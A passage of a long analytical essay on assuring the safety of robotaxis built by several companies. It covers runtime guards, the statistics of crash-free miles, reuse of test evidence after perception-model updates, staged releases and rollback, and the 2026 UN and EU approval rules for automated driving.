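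The fleet would have either a crash every two years or about one a week, rather than that average, because all 1,000 cars depend on the same ten statements, so adding more cars would not spread the risk.

Six of the ten doubts involve more than one company. In every row of the table, one company relies on the assumption and a different one can keep it true, so no company's own safety case fully covers it. The development interface agreement is the natural place to name an owner for each assumption, who must keep the evidence current and warn the other companies when it changes. The integrator is the obvious default owner because it makes the overall argument, but it cannot measure tyre grip in the fleet company's depot, so it needs a contractual right to the measurements.

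### Why testing needs understanding behind it

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone can never justify the confidence that society expects of its most critical systems. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failure, the chance that it will run that long again without failure is only about even. A passenger aircraft must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours of flight. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about a billion hours of flight, or more than a century with 1,000 aircraft.

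Aircraft makers can still justify it because they have other reasons, before any long test, to be confident that the design contains few or no faults. They identify hazards, write requirements that control them, and check that the design meets those requirements and that nothing extra in it does harm. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that someone who starts with 95 per cent confidence that a system has no faults can expect ten times as many trouble-free hours as the tests have shown.

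The robotaxi figures show why prior confidence helps so much. The integrator begins with a 10 per cent doubt. If the doubt is justified, the cars will average one serious crash every million miles and have only about a 5 per cent chance of covering 3 million miles without one. If they cover that distance without a serious crash, the doubt falls to about 0.6 per cent by Bayes' rule. The same miles would reveal much less about a fault that causes a crash every 50 million miles.

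Bloomfield and Rushby think the necessary understanding of learned components is not currently possible, because no one can show from a component's internal workings that a property holds in all circumstances. A supplier's design files for a learned component would therefore not give the integrator the understanding that a brake maker's drawings do.

How far this argument applies to robotaxis depends on how safe they have to be. Bloomfield and Rushby, relying partly on a remark by a former head of Volkswagen, suggest that the public may demand cars 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which would put them in the same safety range as airliners. If people accept cars that are clearly but only moderately safer than human drivers, testing and experience can provide much more of the evidence for safety.

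### Simpler guards

Bloomfield and Rushby do not expect anyone to prove a learned component safe, so they propose surrounding it with simpler parts that engineers can understand. A runtime monitor, which they also call a guard, is a separate component that checks the system while it runs and can force a safe action.

Many times a second, a guard in the robotaxi might read the car's speed and the distance to the nearest object ahead, calculate how far the car needs for an emergency stop, and take over the brakes if the car is about to run out of room. At 30 miles an hour, with braking of 6 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car would travel 2.7 metres during the delay and about 15 while braking, so the guard would act when the object is 17.7 metres away. An engineer can completely check the guard's few lines of physics, and the guard does not depend on how the learned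 planner chose its path.

The guard's usefulness depends on how it detects objects in the road. If it takes the distance from the same perception model as the driving software, neither will detect a pedestrian whom the model misses. The guard will calculate that the road is clear, which is correct for the data it receives. It can therefore catch bad decisions by the driving software but not errors in perception. Waymo, for example, checks its cars' behaviour against object descriptions that come from its own driving model, and that particular check presumably has the same limit.

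Giving the guard its own perception helps, but less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest. If the main system and the guard each missed one pedestrian in 10,000, and their misses were independent, both would miss only one in 100 million. But if a tenth of the main system's misses came from scenes where the guard fails too, both would miss one in 100,000, which is 1,000 times as many. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that nobody can feasibly prove independence, because some scenes are hard for any sensor or model. They mention the 2023 accident in San Francisco in which a human driver's car threw a pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi, an event that was probably in no one's test set.

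The best guards need no learned perception. A drone that must stay within a fixed block of airspace can check its position by satellite navigation, and a conventional autopilot can turn it back. A shuttle bus on its own fenced track needs very little perception. A robotaxi among pedestrians has no comparable guard. Radar with conventional software can detect that something solid is ahead, but it may also brake hard for a cardboard box that the main system had rightly decided to drive over. Braking also doesn't help against a car coming from the side.

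Bloomfield and Rushby propose using several layers, as nuclear power stations do. One system controls the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if the others fail. In a car, a second learned system with its own perception could steer away from trouble early, so that the crude emergency brake would rarely have to act. The overall argument would depend on the emergency brake, and the second learned system would only have to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers and following drivers to tolerate. They also suggest several emergency guards, each for a narrow situation such as dense traffic or a motorway, with a detector to select between them.

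That detector could itself become a weak point. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that a detector of operating conditions will make errors if it relies on learned perception. Developers estimate its error rate from collected examples, but before deployment they cannot check whether those examples represent what the car will meet. The safety argument therefore depends on keeping the detector's job very simple.

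In the invented service, the carmaker would be a better owner for the emergency guard than the perception company, which would tend to repeat its own assumptions. The carmaker understands the brakes and can fit a radar that the perception model does not use. The integrator should set the requirements and test the guard together with its driving software, because people will want to disable a guard that interrupts ordinary stops. Volvo's factory braking could have served as such a guard in Tempe, but the two companies switched it off because it conflicted with Uber's system. The interface agreement should therefore forbid disabling the guard without the consent of both the carmaker and the integrator. The carmaker should also keep the guard out of the quarterly updates and check whether its own emergency braking contains a learned model, perhaps from the same supplier.

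### Can results from the whole car replace the argument?

An engineer at a robotaxi company could object that all this effort goes into the wrong evidence, because driving the finished car tests every component and interface at once, including the assumptions nobody wrote down. If 1,000 cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets, it hardly matters that the integrator cannot explain each component.

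I find much of this persuasive for harms that are frequent enough to count, and a safety case that left out whole-car results would be poor. They measure the outcome directly, so the company doesn't have to add up ten separate doubts. Before launch, however, the company has only tests, and the people who ride in the first cars bear the risk while it collects the rest of the evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way to manage that risk, called bootstrapping. The company can start with a few cars, justify only the first 100,000 hours, and use that experience to justify the next, larger step, so it does not need confidence in the fleet's whole lifetime on the first day. With good prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to begin. The invented fleet at full size would drive 100,000 hours in about three weeks at 30 miles an hour, so the method requires a slow start. The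 safety engineer Philip Koopman has criticised bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated miles. Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts it when there is justified confidence beforehand, which the component evidence can help provide.

Statistics from the whole car are also reliable only if the future resembles the past. A new perception model every quarter makes that less likely, as does a move to a city with different weather. A good average also does not identify which supplier's part to repair when something goes wrong. I would give the whole-car record more weight than any number of supplier reports when the system is stable and the harms are common, but the record is too short to rely on alone for rare disasters or for a system that changes every few months.

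### Safety cases for end-to-end driving models

All the methods of division described so far assume that a car has parts with separate jobs. A model trained end to end has no clear boundary between perception and planning, so an engineer cannot write a separate safety argument for each.

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for SimLingo, a model that takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and produces driving actions with an explanation in words. Instructions add a hazard, since a passenger might tell the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it. The researchers divided the argument by what the car must do, listing five functions, including reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. One part of the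 argument claims that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions in these situations, and another part claims that it accepts safe ones.

Engineers can therefore still break the argument into pieces, but the pieces no longer match separate parts or suppliers, because all of SimLingo's functions depend on the same trained numbers. In a conventional car, new brake software leaves the evidence about sign recognition mostly intact. If engineers retrain SimLingo to handle lane changes better, they may also change how it responds at intersections, so they have to recheck every branch of the argument. The argument also needs many claims. One for each of the five functions in each of the nine situations makes 45, and 99 per cent confidence in each would guarantee only 55 per cent confidence in the whole. The real figure could be much higher, because claims about one model may well be true or false together,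 but nobody knows how much higher.

This is an early test of the method on SimLingo, a model that drives only in the CARLA simulator. Yu and colleagues show more about how to arrange a safety argument than about whether the model is safe. Their choice of structure does have support elsewhere, as the National Academies also recommend dividing a car's task into situations, setting separate accuracy targets for each, and having an independent team collect the test data.

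The Lucid robotaxi suggests that a safety case can still be divided by component at the boundary between Nuro's software and Lucid's car, where an ordinary contract still works. Nuro's software includes a model trained end to end, so the argument about its driving probably has to be organized by situation and function. Suppliers further upstream are harder to place, because a company that sold training images or a pretrained network for such a model has influenced all of its driving, and no single branch of the safety case would contain its contribution.

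## How much earlier test evidence survives an update?

The integrator in the invented robotaxi service writes its safety case for a car with one perception model, and three months later the perception company delivers another. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) point out in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* that changing a learned component can invalidate an accepted safety case. Some of the old evidence still holds, such as track measurements of braking force, which a new perception model does not alter. Evidence from miles driven on public roads is harder to reuse because it depends on every component at once, and it takes the longest to replace.

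### How many miles a claim needs

Suppose a car has serious crashes at a constant average rate of λ per mile, and that one crash does not make another more or less likely. The chance of driving n miles without a crash is then e^(−λn). To test a claim that the rate is below λ, the company picks a small chance α of being fooled and drives far enough that a car with rate λ would get through without a crash only that often:

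e^(−λn) = α, which gives n = −ln(α) / λ

If the car completes n miles without a crash, the company can claim a crash rate below λ with confidence 1 − α. This means that a car with a crash rate of λ or higher would pass the test with probability at most α. The confidence level is not the probability that this car's crash rate is below λ.

For 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. Demonstrating a rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the record of American drivers, therefore takes about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. At 50 million miles a year, the invented fleet would need six years. A RAND Corporation study reached 275 million miles in the same way, starting from a slightly higher rate for human drivers, according to Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

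With a new perception model every quarter, each version drives only 12.5 million miles. If there are no fatal crashes in that distance, the formula supports only a rate below one per 4.2 million miles, 24 times the target. A fleet of 24,000 cars could cover the required 300 million miles in a quarter, but passengers and pedestrians would already have borne the risk that the test was meant to rule out.

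If the car has one fatal crash, the company needs about 474 million miles instead of 300 million to make the same claim. After two, it needs about 630 million. An acceptable car can also fail the 300-million-mile test. A car whose true rate is exactly one fatal crash per 100 million miles would have three in that distance on average, and only a 5 per cent chance of having none. Even a car ten times safer would have at least one, and so fail, about a quarter of the time.

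The formula requires far fewer miles for common harms. Supporting a claim of less than one injury crash per million miles takes 3 million miles without such a crash, which the fleet drives in about three weeks. Quarterly updates therefore leave enough time to gather evidence about frequent crashes, but not about deaths.

All these figures assume a constant rate. The software, roads, weather and traffic have to stay much the same, and the company has to hear about every crash. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a constant rate may still be a fair approximation through small updates if a conventional safety system catches most of the learned components' failures. But they note that an update changes the failures the safety system has to catch. A safety system that handled the old model's mistakes well may not handle the new model's.

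### When old miles can still count

The simplest policies are to count all the test miles driven before the update or none of them. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too strict, since small changes rarely ruin a reliable system. Counting every earlier mile is too generous, because small changes do sometimes ruin one.

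In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a middle course between relying fully on earlier test evidence and discarding it. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states a few beliefs that the evidence can justify, then calculates the worst result consistent with them. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior probability distribution, and assessors who have to invent one may make it too optimistic without noticing.

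Here the assessor states two beliefs. One is a confidence of 1 − a that the old system fails on at most a share p of the occasions when it has to act. The other is a confidence of c that the new system is no worse than the old. The chance that both are true is at least w = c − a. If the new system then handles n occasions without failure, its expected chance of failing on the next one is no greater than the largest value of

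[w × p(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − w) × z(1 − z)ⁿ] ÷ [w × (1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − w) × (1 − z)ⁿ]

for any z between p and 1. The terms with w cover the case in which both beliefs are true and the new system only just meets the old limit. The terms with z cover everything else. A system that always fails would be caught by the first test, so the most worrying z belongs to a system that fails often enough to matter and rarely enough to have passed.

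One of the paper's examples uses p = 0.001, a = 1 per cent and c = 90 per cent, so w is 0.89. Before any tests, the worst case is an 11 per cent probability that the system always fails, which makes the expected chance of failure about 0.11. After ten successes, the worst z is about 0.096. A system with that z would pass ten tests 37 per cent of the time, so its probability falls from 11 to 4.4 per cent, and the expected chance of failure falls to about 0.005. After 1,000 successes, the expected chance of failure is 0.00104. It never drops below 0.001, however many more tests the system passes, because the assessor never claimed that the old system was better than that.

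Littlewood and colleagues prove that treating the new system as if it were the old one is too optimistic once testing begins, even if everyone is certain that the new system is no worse. If the old system was poor, the new one may be mediocre, and a mediocre system passes many tests that a poor one would fail.

Zhao and colleagues applied the same approach to cars. They suppose that, before road testing, the developer is 90 per cent confident that its car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The developer then needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95 per cent confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. The table shows how many more miles the developer needs after an update, and adds the time the invented fleet would take to drive them.

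| Confidence that the update made the car no less safe | New miles without a death | Time for the invented fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | About 19 million | 4.6 months |
| 80% | About 170 million | 3.4 years |

At 80 per cent, the company needs more miles for the new version than it needed for the old one, because its strong initial belief was about the old version and an uncertain comparison supports only a weaker belief about the new one.

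Even if the integrator were 99 per cent sure that the update did no harm, a quarterly schedule would be too fast, because the next version arrives before the fleet has driven the required 19 million miles. By the same formula, the 12.5 million miles that the fleet drives in a quarter would be enough only if the integrator were about 99.4 per cent sure. The invented fleet would also need almost 17 months to drive the old version's 69 million miles, but it never keeps a perception model for more than three months.

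### What the integrator must know about the update

How much of the earlier evidence still counts therefore depends on how sure the integrator can be that the new version is no worse, and on why. Salako and colleagues compare several reasons for that confidence. If engineers add an independent safety monitor and change nothing else, the new system should fail only in situations where the old one would also have failed. A bug fix supports a similar but weaker argument, because fixes sometimes introduce bugs. A replacement developed by a better process gives less reason for confidence, because better processes produce better systems on average but not every time.

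A retrained perception model is more like the replacement than the bug fix, because it introduces negative flips, which are errors on inputs the old model handled correctly. Littlewood and colleagues add that a component can meet its own specification better than its predecessor and still make the system worse, if the specification misdescribes what the system needs. The integrator's 5 per cent distance correction creates this risk.

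The reason also determines how far old miles can help. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (2022), Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini study updates for which confidence in the improvement does not depend on how safe the old version was, as is roughly true for an added monitor. More old miles then never reduce confidence in the new version, though they can under the weaker assumption behind the table. But before the new version has driven, old miles can raise the guaranteed confidence in its safety only as far as the confidence that the update did no harm. An integrator that is 90 per cent sure of the update can guarantee no more than 90 per cent confidence in the new version's safety, even after a billion good miles with the old one. If the new version then drove for a quarter without a fatal crash, that figure would rise to about 91 per cent for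 the target of one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

To use these results honestly, the integrator needs to know what the supplier changed, which cases now give a different result, and which of its own settings were tuned to the old model. It also needs a record of how often such updates have made a whole car worse, but that record will cover few updates. By the testing formula, 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one update in 100 does harm would take about 300 harmless updates in a row, or 75 years of quarterly deliveries. Tests of the particular update can support a stronger belief that it is harmless than the record alone can, but an assessor should be suspicious of a claim of 99.4 per cent.

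Old miles also lose relevance when the surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate an example in which a car moves from winter to summer driving with its software unchanged. Even with 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. They leave simultaneous changes to software and surroundings for future work, though a robotaxi company faces both constantly.

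A company also can't simply extrapolate from a run of improving versions. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted trends to 51 months of Waymo's records of human drivers taking over from the software, which Waymo kept updating during that time. Such trends are useful for planning, but the next version can break them. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude in their safety case templates that every software version needs some road testing of its own.

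### Tracing what the update affects

In a change-impact analysis, engineers start from the changed component, trace everything that depends on it, and decide which evidence they can keep. For a new perception model, the integrator could keep the carmaker's brake measurements and the fleet company's tyre records, but it would have to repeat its tests of detection, timing and position errors, and recheck the braking threshold. Only the integrator can do the whole analysis, because no one else has the whole safety case, but it relies on the supplier to describe the change accurately. The integrator will also miss any dependence that nobody has written down, such as the fleet company's use of confidence scores to schedule lens cleaning.

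Simulation results need the same sorting. After a model is retrained, a simulator may remain close enough to reality for some claims but not for others, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026). For example, the old model might have recognised simulated pedestrians by their outlines, which the simulator draws well, while the new one relies more on the texture of clothing, which the simulator draws badly. The paper calls for experiments that compare targeted retesting with full retesting after a known change and count the wrong verdicts that targeted retesting fails to catch. Until researchers run these experiments, an integrator that keeps half its old evidence is relying mainly on engineering judgement.

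### Regression tests and simulation

Regression tests are earlier tests that engineers rerun to check that an update has not broken anything. The perception company can run them on its labelled images, but only the integrator can run them on the assembled software. Rerunning them restores direct evidence about the situations they contain. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of several companies, recommends adding failures, driver interventions and new situations from the road to the test collection. The collection still cannot contain situations that nobody has met or imagined.

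Running every test for every version of every car takes a long time. Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, tested a cruise control and a lane-keeping function on seven simulated vehicles in up to 22 driving scenarios, and the full set of 224 tests took 59 hours. Their method records how close each test came to failing before the update. If the car must stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle in front, a test in which the gap shrank to 21 metres is more critical than one in which it never fell below 60. After an update, engineers run the most critical tests first and can skip some that are less critical or that repeat a scenario with a similar vehicle.

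Across five updates, skipping some tests saved about 3.3 hours on average, but the tests that were run included only 78.8 per cent of those that would have revealed a failure. For a safety function, the time saved does not justify missing a fifth of the useful tests. Running the critical tests first and then the rest of the set finds problems sooner without extra testing. This ordering works best when the cases that were difficult before an update remain difficult after it, but a retrained perception model may fail a case that its predecessor passed by a wide margin.

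Simulation lets the integrator test the new version in crashes it could never stage on a road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo ran each candidate version through a set of simulated conflicts, counted collisions and likely serious injuries, and compared some of the simulations with test-track runs of the same software. An integrator with several suppliers can do the same only if the perception company lets it run the model freely and the carmaker provides an accurate simulation of the brakes.

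None of this produces a single number that determines whether to release an update. *In the Driver's Seat* found that companies combine measurements, requirements and engineering judgement without a universal threshold. Waymo took a similar view in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), which treats readiness as something to reassess for new software versions.

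### Running the new version without control

In shadow mode, the new model runs in the car on live sensor readings while the old model continues to drive. Engineers compare their outputs and review the disagreements. In two weeks, the invented fleet could expose a new perception model to about 1.9 million miles of real street driving, including umbrellas, roadworks and other things missing from the test set.

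This requires at least three companies to cooperate. The perception company supplies the model, the integrator connects it and records the outputs, and the fleet company lets it run in its cars. The car's computer also needs room for both models. If it doesn't have enough, engineers can run the new model later on recordings, provided the cars saved the full sensor data.

Shadow mode is good at finding negative flips on the fleet's own routes, but if both models miss the same pedestrian, there is no disagreement to review. It is also much weaker at testing new driving software than new perception models. If the new software would have pulled out in front of a van while the old software waited, the test can't show whether the van would have slowed down. Shadow miles therefore cannot replace crash-free miles in the testing formula.

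### Releasing to a few cars, and going back

A staged release gives the update to a few cars and adds more as long as nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how quickly a company can expand the release. In one example, the company is 80 per cent confident that its cars cause no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and it wants at least a 90 per cent chance of completing the next stage without an accident. Each stage can contain three times as much driving as all the previous stages together, so a company that starts with one test car in the first month can run three in the second and twelve in the third.

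If the integrator met the same conditions and used one-week stages, it could give a new perception model to 20 cars, then 60, 240 and 960. This would take four weeks and about 1.2 million miles. That mileage would support only the claim that the crash rate is below one per 400,000 miles, so the stages are useful mainly because they limit the damage from a bad update. Suppose an update has a fault that causes a crash every 100,000 miles on average. If the integrator released it to all 1,000 cars at once, it would cause nearly ten crashes in the first week. With the staged release, the integrator would have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one crash by the end of the third week, when fewer than a third of the cars would have received the update.

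The integrator and the fleet company can run such a release together if they control which cars receive which version. They lose that control when a supplier hosts its model and switches every customer at once. The first cars should also drive on varied routes, since 20 cars in a dry suburb will not reveal a fault that appears in heavy rain downtown.

Rollback (returning to the previous version) is the only one of these measures that can make almost all of the old road record apply again, and only if everything around the model is restored too. If the integrator removed its 5 per cent distance correction for the new model and then reinstalled the old model without restoring the correction, the car would underestimate the distance to pedestrians and brake too early. That combination of versions may never have been driven on the road. The integrator should therefore store and restore tested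 sets of components rather than single files. A rollback also brings back every fault that the update fixed.

### The cost of not updating

A company could avoid most of these problems by freezing its software, but it would also keep the faults it knows about. Suppose the current perception model has a known weakness that causes one serious crash per 10 million miles, and the new model removes it. With the old model, the hypothetical fleet would have about five such crashes a year, or about 30 over the six years needed to finish the 300-million-mile test.

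The new model might have a worse fault. Assume that the worst realistic fault would cause a crash every million miles and go uncorrected for a quarter. In that quarter, the old model would cause 1.25 crashes and a bad update would cause 12.5. Updating would still prevent crashes on average if the chance of a bad update were below 10 per cent. If a four-week staged release and a prompt rollback limited a bad update to two crashes, updating would be better as long as that chance was below about one in three, even allowing for the delay in fixing the old fault.

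An integrator can therefore have good reason to install an update long before it can show that the updated car meets its safety target. Requiring that much evidence before installation would keep known faults on the road. The argument is weaker when the company has another option, such as avoiding certain streets or hours until it has tested the fix properly. It also applies only to updates that fix dangerous faults. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues point out that developers may change a car to improve its performance, which is no reason to think it has become safer.

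Suppliers often bundle repairs with improvements, so an integrator that wants a repair must also accept, for example, smoother cornering and three new object categories. For conventional software, the integrator could reasonably ask for the repair alone, which would make it easier to argue that the new version is no worse. But repairing a learned component usually means more training, which can change the model's behaviour in any situation, so a small correction in the surrounding software may be safer for now.

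## What does a certificate cover when the system changes after approval?

An integrator with good reason to install an update may still need an authority's permission first. Traditionally, a certificate of approval covers a fixed design and has one named holder. It also refers to a file that records the approved configuration, so an inspector can tell whether a product matches it.

A headlamp fits this model well. A laboratory measures the beam, the authority approves the design, and the manufacturer commits to making every later headlamp match the one tested. Under Regulation 2018/858, the EU's framework law for vehicle approval, the manufacturer must promptly tell the authority about any change to the details recorded in the approval file, such as a different lens. The authority then decides whether to revise the certificate without new tests, extend it after further checks, or require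 a new approval.

The procedure works only as well as the file describes the product. Suppose the file for the hypothetical robotaxi mentions "a learned perception model that uses six cameras". The perception company could replace every number in the model, and that description would still be accurate. If the file instead contains the digital fingerprint of the approved model, every update changes the recorded particulars, and the authority must decide four times a year about one component of one car. Neither description helps the authority tell a harmless update from a dangerous one.

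Having a single certificate holder also works better for a headlamp than for a robotaxi. The carmaker knows the brakes and the integrator knows the driving software, but neither can inspect or change the perception model. Whichever of them holds the certificate is responsible for a component that a third company changes every quarter.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two closely related sets of rules for automated driving. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Each country in that agreement is expected to start adopting all or part of GTR 26 into its law, or explain in writing why it can't, according to NHTSA's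 *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but under a legal notice from the United Nations (2026), governments have six months from 30 July to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

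The rules contain much less of the headlamp kind of testing than older vehicle regulations. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told governments in March that the rules rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, likewise says that the draft GTR set no objective, quantitative performance requirements and prescribed no technology.

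Under the UN rules, auditors examine the manufacturer's safety management system, whose procedures must cover the driving system's whole life. The manufacturer must also test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and present a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), regulators are expected to audit the manufacturer's analysis of driving scenarios to check whether it covers what a company could reasonably foresee.

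After launch, the manufacturer must monitor the system's performance and report significant safety events. Each vehicle must also have a recorder for safety-related data. Sidley adds that the draft GTR required the recorder's output to be in standard formats, with an explanation from the manufacturer, so an investigator should not need the integrator's own tools to read it.

An approval of this kind covers how a company works more than it covers a particular design. This suits software that changes every quarter, because the company's procedures can stay the same while the model changes. The audit is then useful only to the extent that those procedures let the company find out what its suppliers have done.

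### What the UN rules ask about suppliers and changes

The UN rules make the manufacturer responsible for managing its suppliers. The draft GTR that NHTSA published in January 2026 had a section on supply chain management. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, described this section as requiring the manufacturer to manage the driving system's safety requirements through the supply chain and document how it does so. The drafting group accepted minor amendments after January, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

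In the invented service, the integrator would therefore have to pass safety requirements down to the perception company, which might pass some of them on to its image vendor. An auditor could check whether the integrator had done this. But the companies can pass a requirement such as "detect 99 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres" down the whole chain, and report good test results back, without anyone learning that the integrator's test scenes came from the same vendor as the training images.

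The rules are less clear about when a change needs a new decision. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group's May 2026 list of future work includes "system updates and thresholds" and a review of how countries recognise one another's approvals. In October the Netherlands proposed a management system for AI that covers data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. One of its aims, according to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs, is to avoid "re-approval of model updates". Authorities would audit how the company changes its models instead of approving each new model.

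The Dutch proposal would spare authorities many decisions they are badly placed to make. It would also remove the only outside check on a new model before it reaches the road. An audit can establish that the integrator always runs regression tests before installing a model, but not that the tests include the cases the new model gets wrong.

Japan raised a further problem with the same group in October, which is that engineers have trouble reproducing the behaviour of models trained end to end or tracing the cause of an accident. Japan proposed to identify the issues, discuss whether these models need separate requirements, and only then amend the rules. Regulation 185 may therefore take effect before governments agree on how to treat the kind of model that Nuro uses in the Lucid robotaxi.

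When countries recognise each other's approvals, one authority's judgement affects the others too. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for approval authorities would also apply to an authority that only receives another country's approval. Britain's representative replied that they would apply only to the authority that grants it. If a small country with two qualified engineers approves a robotaxi, other countries may have to accept the approval without having anyone with the expertise to check it. If every country instead examined every safety case, scarce experts would spend their time repeating each other's work.

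Some details are still being worked out. Britain has pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them. A guidance document on evidence and interpretation went to the UN forum in November, and governments may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Authorities could therefore be granting approvals for the first few weeks with only a draft of the guidance.

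### Regulation 156 and the EU rules

A separate UN rule, Regulation 156, has governed software updates since 2021. It requires the manufacturer to run a software update management system, which an authority audits and certifies for up to three years. The manufacturer must be able to identify every version of the approved software and the hardware it runs on. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must identify which vehicles will receive it and check whether the update is compatible with their last known configuration. It must also record whether the update affects any approved system or adds a function that the vehicle did not have at approval.

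For a car with several suppliers, the most demanding item is that the manufacturer must have a process for identifying how the updated system and other systems depend on each other. An engineer can do much of this for conventional software by reading the interface documents. But even a sound process can miss a dependence on the perception model that nobody has written down, such as the fleet company's use of confidence scores to schedule lens cleaning.

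Regulation 156 helps with silent file updates because it requires the manufacturer to hold the data needed to verify each approved version. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working party also adopted amendments on software identification and updates in September 2026. But identifying a version doesn't establish how it drives. Two models with different fingerprints may drive almost identically, and models can drive very differently even when their test scores are nearly the same.

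The EU has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. According to one of its recitals, performance tests are not enough for systems this complex. The manufacturer must also provide documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk to occupants and other road users throughout its lifetime. The regulation requires a safety management system to support that claim.

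The manufacturer therefore remains responsible for safety over the car's lifetime, whoever wrote the component that changed. The consolidated text of 2026 also requires notice of changes to the sensors. Retraining the model that processes a camera's images can change the car's behaviour as much as replacing the camera, but it is harder to notice because the parts list stays the same.

The EU will probably bring Regulation 185 into its own approval system soon after the UN process ends, according to Inside Global Tech. Manufacturers would then need approval under the regulation to sell cars in the EU that can drive themselves at least part of the time.

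The United States has no approval of this kind for cars. A manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the federal standards, and NHTSA acts afterwards if it does not. Most of those standards were written for cars with human drivers and cover separate parts, such as brakes or lights. In July 2026 NHTSA began gathering comments, due by July 2027, for new voluntary guidance on automated driving, with possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and monitoring after deployment. The Lucid robotaxi's California permits are closer to a certificate than anything the federal government issues.

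### What carmakers and suppliers asked for

NHTSA's request for comments on the draft GTR drew replies from groups representing carmakers and suppliers. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation represents the makers of most cars sold in the United States, as well as suppliers and technology companies. MEMA (2026) represents the suppliers. Both groups supported adoption at the UN but wanted changes before any of it became American law.

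MEMA asked NHTSA to judge compliance for the whole vehicle rather than require individual suppliers to prove that the driving system is safe. A supplier usually doesn't control the system's architecture, its operational design domain or how an operator uses it. A radar maker, for example, cannot show that a robotaxi will stop for a pedestrian, so requiring it to would produce little more than paperwork.

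The Alliance described the supply chain as "extraordinarily complex and multi-tiered". It warned that manufacturers may have limited knowledge of their suppliers' suppliers, that some of those companies are outside the regulator's jurisdiction, and that contracts and intellectual property may restrict what they can document. It asked for supply chain requirements proportionate to the risk.

Each request is reasonable, but together they leave a gap, because the company with the legal duty says it can't see far enough up the supply chain, and the suppliers that can would have no duty to the regulator. MEMA has a good argument against making a perception company prove that a car is safe, but that argument is much weaker against making the company disclose changes to its own model, which it knows better than anyone. Neither group proposed a disclosure duty of this kind, and both asked for strong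 protection of confidential information.

MEMA also asked for rules that support prompt over-the-air updates. The Alliance asked that small adjustments to the operational design domain not require full recertification, and warned that heavy documentation can "freeze specifications" and slow improvements. The last section's arithmetic partly supports both groups, since a delayed repair leaves a known fault on the road, but it doesn't show that a given adjustment is small. Extending the service by half an hour into dusk looks incremental in a document, but it may affect a camera's performance more than any other change.

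Some of the Alliance's criticisms concern regulators. The draft required the system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", but gave no way to measure this. It did not set how often audits should happen or clearly state what qualifications auditors need, and it left open whether an independent reviewer of the safety case could work for the manufacturer. The Alliance also thinks that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft expected. The Alliance has an interest in lighter review, but its complaint about measurement is hard to dismiss, because without a way to measure performance, an authority that wants to refuse an update has to argue with a company that knows far more about the update.

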